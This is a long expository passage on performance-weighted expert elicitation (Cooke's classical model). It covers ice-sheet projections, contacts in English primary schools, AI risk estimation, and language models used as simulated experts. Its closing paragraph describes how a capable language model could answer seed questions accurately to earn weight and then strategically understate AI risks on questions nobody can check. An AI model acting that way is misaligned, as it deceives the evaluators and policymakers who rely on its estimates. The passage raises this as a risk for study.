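When so few experts have most of the weight, one expert's misunderstanding can greatly affect the combined estimate. During the London workshop, the analysts realised that "discharge" was ambiguous. Some of the ice that flows out already displaces seawater, so losing it doesn't raise sea level. Four of the 22 experts had counted that ice, and one had a high calibration score and a large weight. The analysts later used an ice-sheet model to correct that expert's Antarctic figures.

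The weights can also be unstable. Cooke and colleagues cross-validated this panel by setting the weights on 13 seed questions and testing them on the other three, in all 560 possible splits. Eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one split, and seven of those eight received all the weight in one split and none in another.

Suppose the 16 true answers fall into an expert's four bins as (2, 6, 6, 2), which gives her a calibration score of 0.40. If three seed questions are held out and their answers all fell within her intervals, leaving (2, 4, 5, 2), her score drops to 0.22. If two of the three fell outside them, leaving (1, 6, 5, 1), it rises to 0.93. An optimised cut-off often gives all the weight to the top scorer, so changes of this size can easily move all of it from one expert to another.

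Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights. This affects the published projections less, because their fixed cut-off of 0.01 spreads the weight over more experts. The projections still depend heavily on the top two experts. Removing either one changed the pooled distributions roughly twice as much as removing anyone else.

### Contacts in English primary schools

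English primary schools closed to most pupils in March 2020 and partly reopened on 1 June. Epidemiologists needed to know how many people a child or teacher meets in a school day, but had few data on young children and none on schools operating under the new rules. For *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies* (2021), Sparks, Aspinall and colleagues asked school staff, most of them heads, deputy heads or subject leaders. They defined a contact as an interaction within 1 m that lasted at least five minutes.

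The 34 volunteers came from a network of schools run by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Seven did not complete the seed questions, which left 27 for performance weighting. Because of the lockdown, the analysts replaced the usual workshop with a video briefing, emailed questionnaires and six follow-up interviews.

| Group | Mean daily contacts before the closure | 90% range | Reduction after reopening |
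|---|---|---|---|
| Younger children (Reception and Year 1) | 15 | 8–35 | 53% |
| Older children (Year 6) | 18 | 5–55 | 62% |
| Classroom staff | 25 | 4–55 | 60% |
| Other staff | 11 | 2–27 | 64% |

Unlike the ranges for the ice sheets, these largely describe differences between people. The analysts asked about the least and most sociable people as well as a typical person, because a few people with many contacts can drive an outbreak. A wide range therefore does not mean that the staff were unsure about the average.

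The classical model also fits this panel less well. When glaciologists disagree about the Greenland ice sheet, at most one of them can be right, but two head teachers who give different numbers may both be right about their own schools. Giving a head teacher little weight for judging uncertainty poorly could therefore also remove information about a kind of school. The volunteers' schools were already larger than average, with 376 pupils compared with 282 nationally.

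Working by email also has drawbacks. Cooke and colleagues advise against sending out questionnaires to measure uncertainty, though they mean mass mailings without the briefing and support these volunteers received. Experts may also look up the seed answers, as may have happened in the Australian defence panel, and an analyst is unlikely to notice this by email.

Two models of infection in schools drew on the panel's answers. *Alternative COVID-19 mitigation measures in school classrooms* describes a simulation of infections in a class that draws each person's number of daily contacts at random from the elicited distribution. The other model, by largely the same team as the elicitation, appears in *Pupils returning to primary schools in England during 2020* (Aspinall, Sparks and colleagues, 2021). It estimates how many schools would have an infected person on the premises, using the staff's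 estimates of how many colleagues had returned to work (65% of teachers and 58% of other staff). For a full return in September, the team projected infected people in 661 to 3,310 of the 16,769 schools if infection in the population stayed at its June level.

Aspinall and colleagues report that official data later supported their projections. This is a weak test of the elicitation, because the result depended mainly on official figures for infection and attendance. The projections were also wide, ranging from 381 to 9,743 schools, or 2% to 58% of the total, when infection levels a quarter and four times as high as in June were included. The contact numbers are harder to check. *Assessing the impact of lateral flow testing strategies on within-school SARS-CoV-2 transmission* notes that data on contacts in schools under distancing rules remained scarce.

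Another study from the same period did compare experts' intervals with outcomes, but without seed questions or weights. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, in April 2020 for four forecasts of the pandemic's impact by the end of the year. The experts gave ranges they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, but on average only 1.8 of the four ranges (45%) did. The 2,086 members of the public who answered the same questions did worse.

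The experts' coverage was poor, but all four outcomes depended on the course of one epidemic, which most of the experts underestimated. As with the seeds on terrorist attacks, a shared mistake could produce several misses. Seed questions might have identified experts who allowed for a worse epidemic, but the study cannot show whether they would have.

### From seeds to distant targets

Performance weighting assumes that experts who judge their uncertainty well on the seed questions also do so on the target questions. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if differences between experts come from circumstances peculiar to the seed questions, the gains in cross-validation might not extend to the target questions.

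The assumption is more plausible for calibration than for knowledge of the subject. Knowing how often one is wrong, and widening one's intervals accordingly, may well be a general habit that carries over from Icelandic glaciers to Antarctica in 2100. But an expert can be excellent at judging measured changes in ice over a few years and have no special insight into whether ice cliffs will collapse in a much warmer world. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* makes the related point that the conditions for calibrated expert judgment are hard to meet when nobody has observed the phenomenon before and its causes are poorly understood.

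The case for leaving out twelve experts in the ice-sheet study depends on whether skill on the seed questions carries over to the ice-sheet questions. If it does, the scoring removed poorly founded estimates that would have raised the mean by over 20 cm. If it doesn't, the scoring discarded most of the panel, including many of its more pessimistic members, for reasons unrelated to the question being studied.

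Observations won't soon show how accurate these projections are. The projections are conditional on two warming paths, and the actual climate may follow neither. Even the estimates for 2050 offer only a weak test, because their 90% intervals are so wide (1–27 cm on the cooler path and 1–38 cm on the warmer one) that almost any plausible outcome will fall inside both. The 2050 outcome will also reveal little about the upper tail in 2100, which matters most for coastal defences.

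The classical model is easier to test on repeated short-range forecasts than on ice-sheet projections. When targets resolve within months, analysts can compare experts' seed scores with their later accuracy on the targets themselves, which is not yet possible for the ice sheets. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, analysts used the model in more than seventy elicitations over 14 years of volcanic activity, asking about the same quantities as conditions changed. Bamber and colleagues cite this record as evidence of consistent performance.

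The published scores and weights at least let outsiders see whose judgments a projection rests on. Anyone who doubts that the seed questions are relevant can use equal weights instead and see how much the answer changes. Others have already reused the ice-sheet panel. For example, *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reran it with language models in place of the experts.

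## What the model could add to judgments of AI risk

There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so analysts who want numbers for such risks ask experts, much as Bamber and Aspinall did for the ice sheets. Benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for testing AI models, give the experts some evidence. But they measure what a model can do, and the experts still have to judge how much harm would follow.

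### How experts estimate AI risk today

In an early attempt, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of a language model. The researchers described the model only by the hardest task it could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises ranked by how long the fastest human team took. The experts considered five tasks, which had taken people from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. They had 15 minutes per task to make a private estimate, discuss it and revise it.

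The organisers supplied a baseline of 25% for a group without AI. The experts put the figure at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Much of the spread came from disagreement between the two discussion groups. One thought such a model would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the other thought isolated exercises are weak evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems. Only seven experts answered every question, and the analysts excluded two for misreading the question, then took an unweighted mean of the remaining answers. Each expert gave a single probability rather than an interval, so coverage could not be checked.

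Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to whole attacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Their team at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, divides a scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage done. Experts estimate how each quantity would change with increasingly capable AI models. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two.

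In one application, nine experts considered ransomware attacks. Lorenz and Fritz report that, for the most capable AI model in the exercise, the panel's median estimates rose from a baseline of 10 criminal groups to 30, and from 200 attempts per group to 400. Multiplying the medians gives a rough increase from 2,000 to 12,000 attempts, before any change in how often attempts succeed.

The SaferAI team gives its experts calibration exercises as practice, but the results do not affect how much each expert's estimates count. To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, runs the scenario with that expert's estimates, and repeats this many times. Every expert is equally likely to be picked, so the pooled distribution weights them equally. Using performance weights would require only a small change to this step, with the computer picking experts in proportion to their combined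 scores. Finding seed questions to score them on would be harder.

The largest of these studies used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and revise their answers over several rounds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated the probability that each risk would cause different levels of harm by late 2030. The highest level, catastrophe, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. When assuming no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

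For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, so it would shrink as more experts joined, even if all of them were wrong. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

None of these three sets of results uses performance weights. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasting of advanced AI lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration. Asking experts seed questions would begin to supply them.

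### What AI seed questions could look like

In one respect, AI suits the classical model better than ice sheets do, because many related quantities become known within months. One example is the top score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

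Suppose an analyst had asked experts in October 2025 to predict the best score published by the end of November 2026. The true value was 41.3%, a more than sixteenfold rise in 13 months. An expert's interval, which runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, had to include that value. The table shows three invented answers, with information scores calculated against a flat background from 0 to 100.

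| 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles | Where 41.3 falls | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 15 | above the 95% quantile | 1.83 |
| 3, 15, 60 | between the median and the 95% quantile | 0.52 |
| 20, 45, 80 | between the 5% quantile and the median | 0.24 |

One miss would not count for much, since a well-calibrated expert misses one question in ten. The question's wording would also matter. Anthropic's announcement gives only about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so whether an upper quantile of 30% counted as a hit could have depended on the closing date or on a rule excluding developers' own results.

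Incident counts could also serve as seed questions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that incident records suffer from selective reporting and often leave out what AI contributed. Asking experts how many incidents a named database will list by a certain date can avoid part of this problem, because the answer can be checked even if the list is incomplete. However, such a question partly tests whether experts know how incidents get reported.

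The best seeds would bear on what the experts disagree about. In the malware study, both groups might have predicted Cybench scores equally well, in which case the scores would not have shown which group was right about real attacks. An uplift study comes closer to that disagreement because it compares how well people perform a task with and without AI. The SaferAI team hopes to register predictions of such results in advance to check its risk models. If each expert gave quantiles for the results, the same predictions could serve as seeds.

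Seed questions would add to an already heavy workload. The SaferAI team says that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field at risk, and few people know both. Small panels also leave few well-calibrated experts to weight. If AI experts are like those on past panels, about three quarters of whom had calibration scores below 0.05, a panel of seven would have about two members above that level.

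### When the answers move together

The answers to many seed questions about AI would be correlated, because the general pace of progress affects most of them. Jackson and colleagues note that capabilities tend to improve together. A model that is good at writing malware, for instance, is probably also good at evading detection.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how this can produce errors in the same direction. Its participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute reported that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems achieved one in July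 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

An expert who made this mistake throughout might have bin counts of (0, 1, 4, 5) on ten seeds, with half the true values above the 95% quantiles. The calibration score would be about 0.0003. If the ten seeds carried only as much information as two independent ones, correcting for dependence would raise the score to about 0.28. The analyst would therefore need to know how strongly the seeds depend on one another, but could not estimate this from ten questions from a single year.

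Choosing calibration questions that depend less on the pace of AI progress would help. An analyst could ask how many participants in an uplift study will complete a task with a particular model, or how an existing model will score on a new test. Repeating the elicitation over several years would also help, because progress might exceed expectations in one year and fall short in another. But much of the risk depends on the pace of progress, and an expert who does well on questions about existing models may still be badly wrong about how soon much more capable ones will arrive.

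The Delphi forecasts will have the same problem when they resolve in 2030. Their averages imply an expected total of at least two catastrophes across the 24 categories, though one event could count in several. If none occur, the panel may have overestimated many separate risks or made a single mistake about the speed of AI progress.

### From measurable steps to a catastrophe

The classical model scores distributions for quantities, but human extinction is a single yes-or-no event. An analyst can partly get around this by dividing the path to a catastrophe into steps, as the SaferAI team does, and asking experts for frequencies. For example, experts could estimate in how many of 100 simulated attacks the attacker will gain access, and a controlled exercise could supply the actual number.

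This works better for cyberattacks, which have a history and fairly well-understood stages, than for scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system, which have no comparable record. Good estimates of each step also cannot make up for a path that the analyst left out. The SaferAI team assumes, for simplicity, that its models include every path to success, and acknowledges that its estimates probably understate extreme outcomes. Participants in the workshop suggested treating such results as lower bounds.

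Experts who are good at forecasting next year's benchmarks may have no special skill at judging catastrophes. The same problem arises with ice cliffs, but some AI questions resolve soon enough to test part of it. An analyst could score experts on seed questions in spring and check in autumn whether the best scorers also did better on harder questions, such as the results of uplift studies. Even if they did, predicting the result of an uplift study is very different from judging the risk of extinction.

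Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject any use of probability estimates for the risk of human extinction from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a sound probability must rest on either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and that neither exists for extinction from AI. In their view, a good record on ordinary forecasts doesn't help, because it hardly shows whether someone overestimates very small risks.

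Simple arithmetic supports this last point. Suppose an expert gives a 1% chance to each of a series of events whose real chance is 0.1%. If none of the first 100 occurs, that is only weak evidence against the expert, because it would happen 37% of the time even if the 1% figure were right. Rejecting that figure at the usual 5% level would take about 300 independent seed questions without a single occurrence, which is more than any panel answers.

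Proponents of the classical model can accept much of this argument. Cooke and Goossens already advise analysts who cannot find relevant seed questions to settle for surveying the range of opinion. The objection is weaker for estimates of intermediate steps, such as the number of attempted attacks, for which there are records and experiments.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests supplementing probability with two other measures. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For example, a die might have one visible side with a star, two visible blank sides, and three unknown sides. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star, and plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. Someone who extrapolates from the visible sides would put the probability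 at 1/3.

Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence between catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. Two experts who both state a 25% probability of catastrophe could divide their confidence very differently, one as 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and the other as 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. Both consider catastrophe a third as likely as no catastrophe, but the first claims to have a lot of evidence and the second almost none. A policymaker who hears only "25%" cannot tell how much evidence an expert claims to have.

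This fills a gap in the classical model. Experts can express ignorance about a quantity by widening their interval, but they can't widen a single probability. However, an expert who assigns 99.6% to ignorance can hardly be wrong, so the answer is very difficult to score. Lohn also lets the analyst discount experts for unreliability. With a reliability of 30%, for example, a division of 0.2, 0.8 and 0 becomes 0.06, 0.24 and 0.7. The analyst has to choose the reliability, and performance on seeds could inform that choice. A calibration score could not simply be used as the reliability, because it is a p-value and not the proportion of an expert's claims that are reliable.

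### Language models as the experts

Language models could relieve the shortage of experts. Lorenz and Fritz created panels by giving one model five different professional backgrounds, and another instance of the model summarised the discussion between rounds. Their rerun of the ice-sheet study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 24 minutes and cost $17.

They first tested the panels on questions with known answers, hiding an AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark and having the panel estimate it from other results. The average error on three benchmarks was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Recall probably does not explain this accuracy, because both models did much worse when they had to state Cybench results from memory.

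The stated ranges were less reliable, containing the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz asked for plausible ranges rather than 90% intervals, so these figures do not strictly measure overprecision. They show, however, that accurate best guesses can come with ranges that often miss the true value.

In the rerun of the malware study, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the more worried human group by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by almost 17. This agreement is weak evidence that GPT-5.1 is accurate, because nobody knows which human group is right. The ransomware rerun produced larger differences. For the most capable AI model, GPT-5.1's median estimates were 27 criminal groups and 310 attempts per group, or about 8,400 attempts in total. Claude's were 175 groups and 900 attempts per group,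 or about 157,500 in total. The human panel's total was 12,000.

Discussion between simulated experts could also make an answer worse. One ransomware question was ambiguous about whether the average ransom should include victims who pay nothing. Four of Claude's five simulated experts included them, contrary to the intended meaning. The fifth read the question as intended and estimated $575,000, but cut the estimate to $275,000 after seeing the group's lower average. Better wording solved the problem, as it might have for "discharge" in the ice-sheet workshop.

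For the ice sheets, both models' medians for 2050 on the warmer path were about half the human median. Lorenz and Fritz pooled the answers with equal weights, so they did not test whether performance weights would improve a panel of models. Weighting five simulated experts from one model might achieve little anyway. In the ransomware study, the choice of model affected the estimates about twice as much as professional background did, and after discussion the backgrounds made almost no difference.

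*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) measured overprecision in language models with estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% intervals contained the true order of magnitude only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely improved coverage. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at the 90% level and 64% at the 99% level. The models tested were small and are now old, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

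Epstein and colleagues then used questions with known answers to correct the intervals. They measured how far each true answer lay outside the model's interval, and widened all new intervals by an amount that would have made the old ones cover the required share of true answers. This brought coverage close to the stated level. The method needs at least nine known answers for 90% intervals and at least 99 for 99% intervals. A language model can easily answer that many questions, but they are far too many for most human panels. The method also assumes that the new questions resemble the old ones, so it does not solve the problem of transfer.

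Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, weighted language models by their performance. The models assigned probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions, and each model's weight was proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it had given to the correct answers on seed questions in the same subject. Zheng and Zhang call these weights "Cooke-style", but the formula is not Cooke's, since it has no calibration score, information score or cut-off.

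On the harder of two tests, these weights raised the accuracy of three strong models from 86.0% with equal weights to 88.0%. With seven models of mixed quality, accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.8%, but the best single model scored 88.0%. When Zheng and Zhang added five artificial experts that were confidently wrong about economics, accuracy on that subject was 67% with equal weights and 89% with performance weights. The weights therefore helped mainly by limiting the damage from bad panel members, and the most persistent differences in the human panels also involved bad members.

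Jackson and colleagues point out that language models used to assess AI risk would be judging the dangers of systems like themselves, and that more capable models might give strategically biased answers. Seed questions offer little protection, because a model could answer them accurately, gain a high weight and then understate the risks on the target questions, where nobody can check its answers. A human expert with a stake in the result could do the same, but simulated experts that all run on one model could share the bias.
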